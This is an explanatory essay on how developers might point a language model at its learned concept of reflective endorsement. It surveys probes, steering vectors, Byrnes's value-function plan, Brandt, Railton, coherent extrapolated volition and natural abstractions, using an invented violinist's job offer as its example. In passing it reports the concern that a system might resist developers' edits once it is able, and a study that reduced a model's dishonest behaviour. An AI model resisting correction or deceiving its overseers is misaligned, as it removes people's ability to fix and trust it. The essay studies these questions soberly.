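# Competing notions of what a person would want on reflection inside one AI model

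## How an AI could be pointed at a concept it already has

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In much of the practical work, developers reward the outputs they like and hope that a suitable goal forms inside the system. Other proposals start from what the system has already learned. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of human text, and it ends up with internal representations of many human concepts. Developers might therefore use a pointing method, a procedure that finds the concept they care about and makes it the target of the model's behaviour.

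One tempting target is what people would want on reflection. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give to something after reflecting under specified conditions, and different conditions give different notions of it. The same person might approve of different things after a week of calm thought than after a century of learning. A model that has learned from human text may hold several such notions, which agree about ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones. If so, a pointing method would select one of them, perhaps without anybody noticing that there was a choice, and a capable AI would act on it.

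### What a text predictor represents

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text from the text so far. After each prediction, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. These weights stay the same from one conversation to the next once training is finished. When the finished model processes a passage, each of its layers computes temporary lists of numbers called activations, which change with every word.

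Networks trained only to predict text form internal representations of feelings and wishes, although the task doesn't mention either. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They gave it no labels for praise or complaint, but one of its 4,096 units learned to track whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9%. When they held the unit at its positive or negative value while the network wrote, the reviews came out positive or negative to match, though some of the negative ones still contained cheerful sentences.

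The network probably learned the concept because a customer's opinion of a product helps to predict the customer's next words. The concept also reflected the data it was learned from. Extra labelled data barely improved accuracy on Yelp reviews of businesses after the first few examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network, trained only on product reviews, was insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere.

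### Directions, probes, steering vectors and fine-tuning

In larger models, researchers usually look for a direction instead of a single unit. The activations at one place in the model are thousands of numbers, which together specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some feature of the text may vary.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. They expected to find them because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a good predictor of human text has a use for the writer's emotional state. They took 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. The direction for fear, say, is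 then a difference of averages:

*v* = (average activation on the fear stories) − (average activation across all the emotions)

A researcher can use *v* to read or change the activation *h* that the model produces on new text. The product *v · h* measures how far *h* lies along *v*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from activations in roughly this way, usually after fitting its own direction to labelled examples. To change the activation, the researcher replaces *h* with *h + αv* while the model is running, where *α* sets the strength. A vector that changes the model's behaviour when added this way is called a steering vector.

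Sofroniew and colleagues used vectors for emotion concepts in Claude both to measure those concepts and to change the model's choices. When they raised the Tylenol dose in a user's message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" went up, although the user reported feeling great and expressed no fear. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The first versions of the vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The team removed the patterns that appeared in neutral text but still expected some contamination to remain.

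Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant with a steady character. The researcher picks only the examples, rather than a direction as in steering, and the training algorithm finds whatever change in the weights fits them.

### Talking about a concept, representing it and acting on it

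People who say that a model "has" a concept may mean that it can talk about the concept, that its activations represent the concept, or that the concept governs what it does. Evidence for one of these is fairly weak evidence for the others.

The best demonstration involves a model's representation of another person's wishes. People who share something they have made sometimes want it acknowledged and sometimes want criticism. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used 120 messages about 60 such objects, in pairs that differed only in an early clause and ended with the same words. In one pair, the first sender was proud of a birdhouse and the second wanted to hear its flaws. Kwon trained a probe on the activations just before the model's reply and tested it on phrasings that were not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe reached 100% accuracy, while a classifier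 that used only the words in the message scored 48%, no better than chance. The probe did almost as well on versions of two models that had received no assistant training, so text prediction alone is enough to produce the representation. In a harder test, the sender never stated the wish, but the context implied it, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for a mother or a piece for a portfolio. Accuracy across six models was then 87 to 95%, though this result is less clean because the words alone gave 65%.

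Three of the six models represented what the user wanted more reliably than they acted on it. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, respected a wish for acknowledgement only 65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98%. The other three models mostly responded well without steering.

Reading a concept accurately from a model does not guarantee good control over it. Kwon found that a simple difference of averages failed to steer the model, even at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and had to search for a vector that worked, which was a classifier's direction from a later layer. At full strength, that vector could also override a user's explicit request.

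Editing a concept can also change what a model says about it without changing how the model acts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An edit to a model's concept of reflective endorsement could fail in the same way, changing the essays it writes on the subject but not how it acts.

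Training a model on what it says when asked to reflect can sometimes change what it does. Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and the model then behaved dishonestly less often in the tasks themselves.

Even a model's internal representation of what a person would want on reflection may be inconsistent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in probing experiments, models' representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while their representations of the facts stayed fairly stable. These experiments concerned beliefs rather than wishes, but a representation of what someone would want after reflection that never took place seems unlikely to be more stable.

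### The four steps of a pointing method

Every pointing method has to do four things, whether or not its designer keeps them apart:

1. Gather candidate representations from what the model has learned.
2. Supply evidence about which one the designer means.
3. Select a candidate that fits the evidence.
4. Connect that candidate to behaviour.

Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) shows the steps clearly. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has in mind a future system with general human-like abilities and two main parts, a world-model that produces thoughts and a value function that scores each thought as attractive or unattractive. Today's language models have no separate value function of this sort, so the plan does not apply to them directly.

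Byrnes compares this to a person who hears their greatest hero declare that the moon is wonderful. The person then values "the moon" much more. They gaze at it, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and would be horrified by a plot to blow it up. He explains this with a simple model in which the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so any thought that includes the moon becomes more attractive.

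The same method could be used with human flourishing instead of the moon. The candidates are all the concepts in the world-model, which will include "human flourishing" if the system has learned from enough human language. The developers show the system YouTube videos, note when someone says "human flourishing", and select the activations that fire at those moments. To connect these activations to behaviour, they edit the value function so that the activations score extremely high, and perhaps set everything else to zero.

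That last edit could leave a system that neglects to charge its batteries, because it values nothing but flourishing. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while useful habits gain new value by serving flourishing, but he admits that the system might later come to prefer the habits. The timing is also difficult, because the developers must step in after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist them. Byrnes calls this the least bad plan he knows and does not claim that it would lead to a good future.

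In 2024, Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, named the wider family of approaches "goals selected from learned knowledge". Reinforcement learning tries to build a goal out of rewarded examples. Herd would instead let a system learn by any effective method, then select its goal from the representations it has formed. He compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien. An alien shown examples of people helping each other might learn something close but wrong, such as condescending charity. Someone who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that one". The comparison shows why the approach is attractive, but it relies on the mind-reader being able to tell kindness from similar concepts.

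Herd puts two other proposals in the same family. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth suggests finding the process an AI uses to search for plans and connecting it to the AI's own concept of the intended target. Wentworth doubts that the candidates will come as a finished list, so developers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language. The other proposal is to tell a language-model agent its goal in plain words. The instruction is then the evidence, the model's interpretation of it selects the concept, and its training to follow instructions provides the connection to that concept.

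Fine-tuning on examples does selection and connection through the same weight changes, so nobody can inspect the chosen concept before it takes effect. Byrnes's plan at least lets the developers pause to inspect it first.

### Flourishing, or someone saying the word?

Byrnes raises a problem with his own plan. If the developers pick out the activations that fire when a character says "human flourishing", they might have found the concept of flourishing, but they might instead have found "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or a person saying them in a YouTube video. All of these candidates could be active at every moment the developers marked, and in that case the evidence fits them equally well. This is the selection problem, and it arises even if the system understands flourishing perfectly, because the evidence doesn't distinguish the candidates. Wentworth made a similar point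 in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which argues that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything about their values, but a designer still wouldn't know which part of it to point to. He hoped that real networks would be easier to work with, because he thought some concepts are natural abstractions, summaries that many different learners would form.

Byrnes proposes that developers first study when the candidate activations fire and what they connect to. They could show the system a thriving village where nobody says the phrase, or a miserable man reading it off a card. Such tests would expose the crude mistakes. Byrnes also concedes that the system's concept of flourishing is likely to be a loose bundle of associations, and the tests would help less with this. Those associations may diverge as the system learns more or considers plans unlike anything it has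 seen, and the developers would have no control over which one it followed. He has since grown more worried about this problem. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that plans of this type have severe and possibly unsolvable issues, and he puts the clash with continuous learning near the top of his concerns.

Reflective endorsement is even harder to check. Byrnes considered using coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but decided against it. He reasoned that flourishing resembles situations one can picture, while he associates extrapolated volition mostly with philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. If someone described a future to him, he would have no idea whether it matched. A model that has read far more might have a firmer concept than his, but developers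 would still need test cases to confirm that they had found it, and there are no examples of humanity after it has finished reflecting.

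## Three ways in which notions of reflective endorsement differ

Developers who want test cases for reflective endorsement first have to decide what kind of reflection they mean. Notions of reflective endorsement differ in three main ways. Depth is how much reflection a notion assumes and how far that reflection may change the person's values. The information condition is what the reflecting person knows or has experienced. The standpoint is whose reflection counts, such as one person's now, the same person's later, a community's or all of humanity's. Each can vary independently, and changing just one can reverse the verdict.

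### Dana's job offer

In an invented example, Dana is a devout violinist who plays at her church's services and at small concerts. A company offers her a well-paid job, but she would have to stop performing because it requires working evenings and weekends. Would she, on reflection, approve of taking it?

Suppose Dana, a gifted violinist, believes God has called her to play at her church. She puts this calling first and her parents, who are short of money, second. If she reflected for many years, she would remain devout but stop believing that God requires her to play, and she would care most about having absorbing work. Her congregation currently thinks that supporting one's parents comes before everything else. After many years of reflection, they would think that people should above all use their gifts.

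Suppose also that nobody in the story knows two facts. The church building has a fault that will force it to close within months, and the congregation will then join a larger church that has no place for a violinist. The job, which Dana expects to be more absorbing than playing, is repetitive.

If each factor has two settings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 notions. Shallow reflection is a week of calm thought that doesn't change basic values, while deep reflection lasts for many years and may change them. Ordinary information is what people in the story believe now, and full information adds every relevant fact, including what each life would be like to live. The standpoint is either Dana's or her congregation's.

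| Standpoint | Depth | Information | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Shallow | Ordinary | Decline | Her calling to play at services |
| Dana | Shallow | Full | Take the job | The services will end, so her parents' needs come first |
| Dana | Deep | Ordinary | Take the job | She wants absorbing work and expects the job to provide it |
| Dana | Deep | Full | Decline | She wants absorbing work and knows that the job is repetitive |
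| Congregation | Shallow | Ordinary | Take the job | Supporting one's parents comes first |
| Congregation | Shallow | Full | Take the job | Supporting one's parents comes first |
| Congregation | Deep | Ordinary | Decline | People should use their gifts |
| Congregation | Deep | Full | Decline | People should use their gifts |

The first row shows the least idealized notion, and changing any one of its settings reverses the verdict. If Dana learns about the building, her calling no longer gives her a reason to refuse. If she instead reflects for years, she loses the calling. If the congregation reflects in her place, her calling was never the top priority.

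The factors also interact. Dana declines the job after a week's thought with her present beliefs, and also after years of thought with full information, but for unrelated reasons. With only the extra time or only the full information, she would take it. Someone who compared only the first two notions might therefore wrongly conclude that idealization makes no difference to her.

Two notions can agree about one case and still differ. With ordinary information, shallow Dana and the deep congregation both decline, but they would disagree about a bad violinist who felt the same calling. More information doesn't change the congregation's answer in Dana's case, but it would if her parents had secretly inherited a fortune.

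The combination of deep reflection and ordinary information is a little artificial, because Dana would have to think for years without finding out anything about the job or the building. In real life the factors are linked, because people learn things while they reflect, and what they learn changes what they care about. Two well-known philosophical definitions rely on that change.

### The fully informed person

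Many philosophers have defined what is good for a person as what that person would want with better information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the supporters of such full-information accounts. These accounts start with the person as she is and improve her knowledge of the world and of what her options would be like. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. Eating pineapple could still be good for this person, even though she doesn't desire it now.

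Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a test for desires, which Sennett sets out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Brandt imagines a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to mind at the appropriate times. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires, those for things for their own sake, so the facts can change a person's basic values as well as their choice of means.

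Brandt's process allows no pressure from anyone's prestige, no evaluative language, no rewards or punishments, and no artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Dana could hear about the building and the job, but not from a pastor who tells her that giving up music would be shameful. Brandt accepts that some desires learned very early may resist any amount of information, and his definition counts them as rational. If Dana acquired her sense of calling as a small child and no fact could change it, her desire to follow it would count as rational.

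Brandt's notion takes the standpoint of a single person and uses whatever information is available to that person. It doesn't specify depth separately, so values may change as much as the facts change them. Two people who go through the same process could therefore end up at very different distances from where they started.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person more information and then asks what they would want their actual self to want. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes about means and ends, and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if it would satisfy what A+ would want to want if he were in A's actual situation.

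Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, who does know, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful.

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A+ already knows everything, so he doesn't want to learn more, but he might well want the ignorant A to want more knowledge. Informing someone may also change their tastes. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and unaware of a music festival near his apartment. With full information David might become a music fan, but the actual David may feel nothing for music and get nothing from the festival. Conversely, a fully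 informed Dana who could vividly imagine every performance ever given might find her church's hymns tedious and not want to play them. She could still want the actual Dana to go on playing, because the actual Dana loves it.

This distinction is about whose life the verdict concerns. It belongs with standpoint, although the same person does the reflecting in both versions. As in Railton's account, every verdict in the table concerns what the actual Dana should do with the life she has. Verdicts about what the idealized Dana wants for herself would need a separate set of rows.

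Railton admits it is hard to tell how definite A+'s wishes are. He suggests building A+ through many small changes of belief, since people can often predict how one new fact would alter someone's desires. But this works only if the order in which A+ learns the facts doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if". He also treats a person's good as relative to a time, because the facts that make something good for them can change.

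### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his proposal for AI, and it asks for far more change than Brandt's or Railton's. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defines the target in a sentence with eight clauses and explains each one.

The clause "knew more" concerns information. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B.

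Two of Yudkowsky's clauses set the depth of reflection. "Thought faster" covers having more time and more intelligence. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" also allows values to change. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause changes Fred's values towards those of the person he already wants to be. It would therefore support Dana's loss of her calling more strongly if she hoped to outgrow the calling than if she would now see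 losing it as a fall from faith.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds more development and makes that development social. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, because living with other people is part of what makes people kinder. He wants the extrapolation to include moral argument between people. This is nearly the opposite of Brandt's rule, which excludes prestige and evaluative language because they could bring in other people's values.

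Yudkowsky takes the standpoint of all humanity, so he needs a way to combine people's wishes. His criterion is that "our wishes cohere rather than interfere." This differs from a majority vote because a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the target as a superposition of the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together, so neither needs revising to match the other.

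The phrase "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" deals with cases where there may be no answer yet. Years of reflection might lead Dana to keep her calling or to lose it, depending on which books she happened to read. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and where there is a lot of it, he wants the AI to leave options open.

The last two clauses let people adjust the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what follows from his desires. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. In effect, these clauses let the people whose wishes the AI is extrapolating choose the depth, information and standpoint. But Yudkowsky points out that the programmers have to write the first version of the procedure, which is used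 to ask them.

He also measures depth by what he calls distance. The person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation after hearing it explained. A medium-distance one would seem obvious only after long education and argument. A long-distance one would be incomprehensible to the person's present self. Dana would probably accept the news about the building at once, so the shallow verdict with full information is a short distance away. The idea that God doesn't require her to play is at least a medium distance away.

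Yudkowsky wanted to trust distant selves more when they forbid something than when they demand it. If humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, he saw a case for stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but no good case for filling people's lives with it. He also didn't mean extrapolated volition to manage every detail of individual lives, so it might not apply to Dana's job. While finishing the essay, he decided that the main purpose of extrapolated volition was to choose what humanity should build next, and that rules such as giving prohibitions more weight than demands might not belong in the first version.

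### Approval from a chosen date

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, avoid imaginary people altogether. They start from the observation that AI systems change what people want, and they define reflective endorsement by what someone actually comes to prefer. Time runs in steps from 0 to a final time *T*. At each step *t* the model keeps track of the state of the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences, written *θ_t*. It also includes what the AI does and how it presents information. The whole sequence is a trajectory, written *τ*. The test is:

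*J*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*) = *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ_T*)

Here *D*<sub>refl</sub> measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. It is high if they would rather have had some readily available alternative, and low if they are content with what happened. An AI's way of acting passes only if the resulting cost, *J*<sub>refl</sub>, stays within a tolerance, *ε*<sub>refl</sub>, that somebody has to choose.

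Suppose an AI adviser persuades Dana to take the job, and her dissatisfaction is scored from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.2. After one year she badly misses performing and scores 0.6, so the advice fails. After ten years she has built a comfortable life around her salary and scores 0.1, so it passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen date. They mention alternatives, such as requiring approval over a period or adding up discounted regret, but use a single date for simplicity.

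The standpoint is therefore that of the same person later, and depth is whatever change has happened by then. Despite the name, the formula doesn't require the person to have reflected. The choice also helps create the preferences used to judge it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less than they did before. If Dana would be glad of the job after taking it and glad of her music after refusing it, both trajectories pass, and the test gives her no basis for choosing between them.

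The information condition is also weaker than Railton's. After ten years Dana knows from experience what the job is like, but she can only guess what the ten years of music she gave up would have been like. Kanwal and Tran make accurate beliefs a separate requirement: the AI may not act in ways expected to increase factual errors that affect someone's preferences, though it need not correct existing ones. Another requirement limits how far and how fast the AI may shift those preferences. These requirements would restrain an adviser trying to talk Dana into liking the job, but they would not give her the knowledge of both lives that Railton's A+ has.

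### Vague words and real disagreement

One of Dana's friends is sure that she would decline the job on reflection, and another is sure that she would take it. They can both be right if the first means what Dana would decide after a week's thought and the second means what she would decide if she knew about the building. "On reflection" can mean either, so the argument may end once the friends explain what they meant.

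The two notions still conflict, however. An AI would encourage Dana to refuse if it acted on one, and to accept if it acted on the other. Clearer wording would reveal this conflict without removing it. Even if the friends agreed on all eight verdicts in the table, they might still argue about which notion should guide the AI. A definition can't settle that dispute, because it is about what ought to count.

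One can check whether the vagueness of "on reflection" matters by making the phrase precise in every reasonable way and comparing the answers. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covers the solar system in paperclips. It is hard to think of a plausible notion of reflection on which he would approve, so one can answer that question without deciding what "on reflection" means. Small differences, such as whether a week of thought means six days or eight, usually don't matter either.

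Writers often use the phrase loosely when they expect this kind of agreement. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful instead of matching people's combined preferences. They defend these standards as what humans aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would want to encounter. The phrase doesn't specify how long people reflect, what they know or which people count. That may be harmless when the claim is that people generally prefer honesty to flattery, but the phrase would not settle a case like Dana's.

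Even a precise notion sometimes doesn't settle what a person would want on reflection. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A. Yudkowsky describes someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't, and calls this kind of inconsistency muddle. Dana could be muddled in the same way and regret whichever choice she made. Defining the notion more carefully wouldn't help, because the inconsistency is in her preferences.

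People have different reasons for asking what someone would want, so human writing contains all these uses. A doctor treating an unconscious patient needs to know what the patient would choose with the values they already had. A financial adviser wonders what a client would do if the client understood the fees. Parents tell children that they will be grateful oneday, and reformers warn that a whole society will look back in shame. Yudkowsky describes even Fred's simple mistake about the diamond in four ways: Fred would be happier with box B, he would look back and wish he had chosen it, he really wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have picked box B if he had known the facts. All four descriptions favor the same box. For Dana they can favor different choices, because she might be happier playing and yet, with her present values, choose the job if she knew that the church was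 about to close.

A model trained to predict text would therefore predict better if it tracked which use a writer has in mind, just as tracking a customer's opinion helps to predict a product review. A worried parent and a moral philosopher would probably finish the sentence "on reflection, she would want" differently. Some uses are probably much more common than others. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because human predictions are unreliable and the urge to interfere is strong. If most people act this way, everyday writing will mostly contain shallow notions about one person, while deep or collective ones will be more common in philosophy, religion and politics.

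## The view that one notion will stand out

A model that tracks many uses of "on reflection" might still have one notion that is much easier to locate than the rest. That notion could have its own direction, while the others exist only as long combinations of simpler concepts. A pointing method would then usually find that one. Wentworth made the best-known argument for expecting something like this, although he wrote about human values in general and did not ask how much reflection they assume.

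### From trees to human values

*Alignment By Default* compares values with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people gives no simple way to locate their values. Similarly, a molecular model of a forest contains every tree but has no part that stands for "tree". To refer to the trees, someone would need a long rule for picking them out of the molecules, which Wentworth calls the embedding of trees in the model.

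In real neural networks the rule is often very short. Networks trained only to predict their data can develop a single neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth noted that this happens across a fair variety of network designs and datasets, so it can't depend on a rare property of one network.

He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction. Most of the detail in a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules or the pattern of its bark, doesn't affect anything far away, because noise wipes it out. A natural abstraction summarises everything about an object that does affect things far away, and it stays much the same wherever one decides that "far away" begins. No real network can represent every molecule, so a network that predicts well will probably represent the summary.

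The last step extends the argument from trees to values. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Values would then be one separable part of the summary. An obvious objection is that human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, which doesn't sound like a natural category. Wentworth replies that a tree is also a messy product of evolution, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest doubt was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the objects themselves.

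He was much less hopeful about using the embedding. If it existed, he thought there was a 10–20% chance that training on data about what people want would produce a system that pursued it. This would require the data to be noisy in just the right way. He put the overall chance of success, across both steps, at about 10%. He also thought researchers might fail to recognise the embedding even if they were looking at it, because nobody knows what type of object to look for.

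Wentworth's definition, applied to reflective endorsement, would count a notion as natural if its verdicts hardly depended on exactly how long the person reflects or which facts they learn. Fred the hunter-gatherer's refusal of a paperclip-covered solar system hardly depends on these details, but the verdicts about Dana's job do. A model could therefore have a natural concept that covers cases like Fred's and leaves cases like Dana's undetermined.

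### Would other concepts fit the training signal better?

One reader asked Wentworth how he knew the network wouldn't also learn many other embeddings closer to the training signal than human values are. Any data on what people want is only a proxy. If developers train a model on quick ratings, for example, the concept "what raters approve of at a glance" will fit the ratings better than "what raters value". This problem especially affects notions of what people would endorse after long reflection, because nobody can collect ratings from people who have reflected for a century.

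Wentworth answered that the space of natural abstractions is "quite discrete", meaning that there usually aren't many concepts very close to each other. He admitted that this wasn't obvious and that he wasn't ready to explain it in full. He also conceded that most simple proxies are so bad that some other natural concept probably lies closer to them than the intended one. For example, if the proxy is what people on Twitter call ethical, he thought the nearest concept probably has something to do with signalling. He hoped that developers would get past bad proxies by trial and error, but he didn't think their chances were very good.

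If natural concepts really are far apart, rough evidence is enough to pick out the right one, so a lot depends on the discreteness claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem that supports a limited version of it. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent *Λ* is natural if it meets two conditions:

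- Mediation: *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | *Λ*) · *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | *Λ*). Once you know *Λ*, learning about one observable tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: *Λ* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>). You can work out *Λ* from either observable alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate it well from any small region, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

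The theorem shows that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. This is because the mediating latent must contain everything the two observables have in common, and a redundant latent consists only of what they have in common. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

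For a fixed pair of observables, then, any two natural latents carry the same information. But a natural latent doesn't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell's examples involve things like gases, coins and dice, not values. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are what Dana does in two different months. Her present priorities might roughly qualify as a natural latent, since either month would reveal them and they would explain much of what the months have in common. The priorities she would have after many years of reflection probably wouldn't, because they don't explain why she practises hymns in both months.

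The natural latent may also change with the choice of observables. If *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are the actions of two members of Dana's congregation, the common factor is more likely to be the community's values than hers. If they are letters she writes at thirty and at seventy, it will include only the values she holds at both ages. Predicting all of these things is useful for modelling human text, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing one pair over another.

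Wentworth later became more cautious about values. In a comment, he distinguished them from the things people care about. People from two cultures might share a concept of liberty, for instance, but disagree about why it matters or how much of it to give up for something else. He said his 70% estimate had been about the things people care about, and he had since raised it to 85% or more. This significantly narrows the claim in the original essay, which refers to "human values". He was less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, and he saw their wide variation across cultures as the main argument against it.

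This distinction makes the case for a single notion of reflective endorsement much weaker. All eight verdicts about Dana draw on considerations such as her calling, her parents' needs and absorbing work, but the notions differ on which should take priority. A model could have a clear concept of each consideration without any one concept of the verdict standing out.

### Predicting where someone's values are heading

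In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to natural abstractions. He thought Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to use concepts fundamentally alien to humans, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave this view a 10–20% chance of being basically right. In an extreme version of that world, even the instruction "do what I mean" could not be translated faithfully into the AI's concepts.

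A commenter on the post gave a different reason to expect a model to represent reflective endorsement. People behave enough like agents with goals that treating them as such is an efficient way to predict them, so an AI that predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly. With less confidence, the commenter also expected the AI to represent where those values would go after further, somewhat coherent reflection, because values change over time in ways that others can partly foresee. The commenter had watched a cousin grow up and could guess in advance what the cousin would come to care about.

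The same commenter pointed out that people often try to explain what they would value if they were more consistent and thought harder, and mostly fail. An AI could predict what they say next much more easily if it had a clear representation of what they were trying to describe. Similarly, someone who knows the right answer to a maths problem is better at predicting students' mistakes. If Dana kept a diary in which she kept changing her mind about whether music was a calling or just work she loved, a model with even a rough representation of the view she was working towards would predict the later entries better.

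This is probably the best argument that a language model has any notion of reflective endorsement, because it is based on the task the model was trained on. It gives less support to the idea that the model has only one such notion. The commenter allowed that a maths problem may have several valid answers, and that it then helps to know their range. The commenter also expected a separate concept of professed values, which people claim but don't act on, because people describe themselves by these values and the descriptions affect what they do. A developer searching the model for what people value on reflection might therefore find their current values, their professed values and the values they are heading towards. The last two would be easy to confuse, because people who talk about what they would want on reflection are often professing ideals.

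Training a model to predict text also rewards it for anticipating how people change, whether or not they improve. The cousin's adult values may come as much from a bad job or new friends as from careful thought. Human writing describes many people who thought something over for a week and many who grew old, but nobody who learned every relevant fact. If prediction makes one notion stand out, it is more likely to be ordinary maturing than anything as demanding as Railton's A+ or coherent extrapolated volition.

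### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky expected an AI to share human concepts for purely predictive features of the natural world, such as electrons. He expected much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. This is a different sense of "reflective" from the one in "reflective endorsement". His example is "easy to understand", which depends on the mind trying to understand. An AI might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective in this sense, and he mentioned coherent extrapolated volition as an even more worrying case.

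The commenter who had made the argument from prediction replied that values do depend on human internals, but so does anything that people strongly influence, so an AI that predicts such things well has to represent those internals. Wentworth gave a similar answer a year and a half later. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept even for a nonhuman mind, if that mind had to predict humans. The AI would not use the concept as humans do, but developers could rely on it for alignment as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically.

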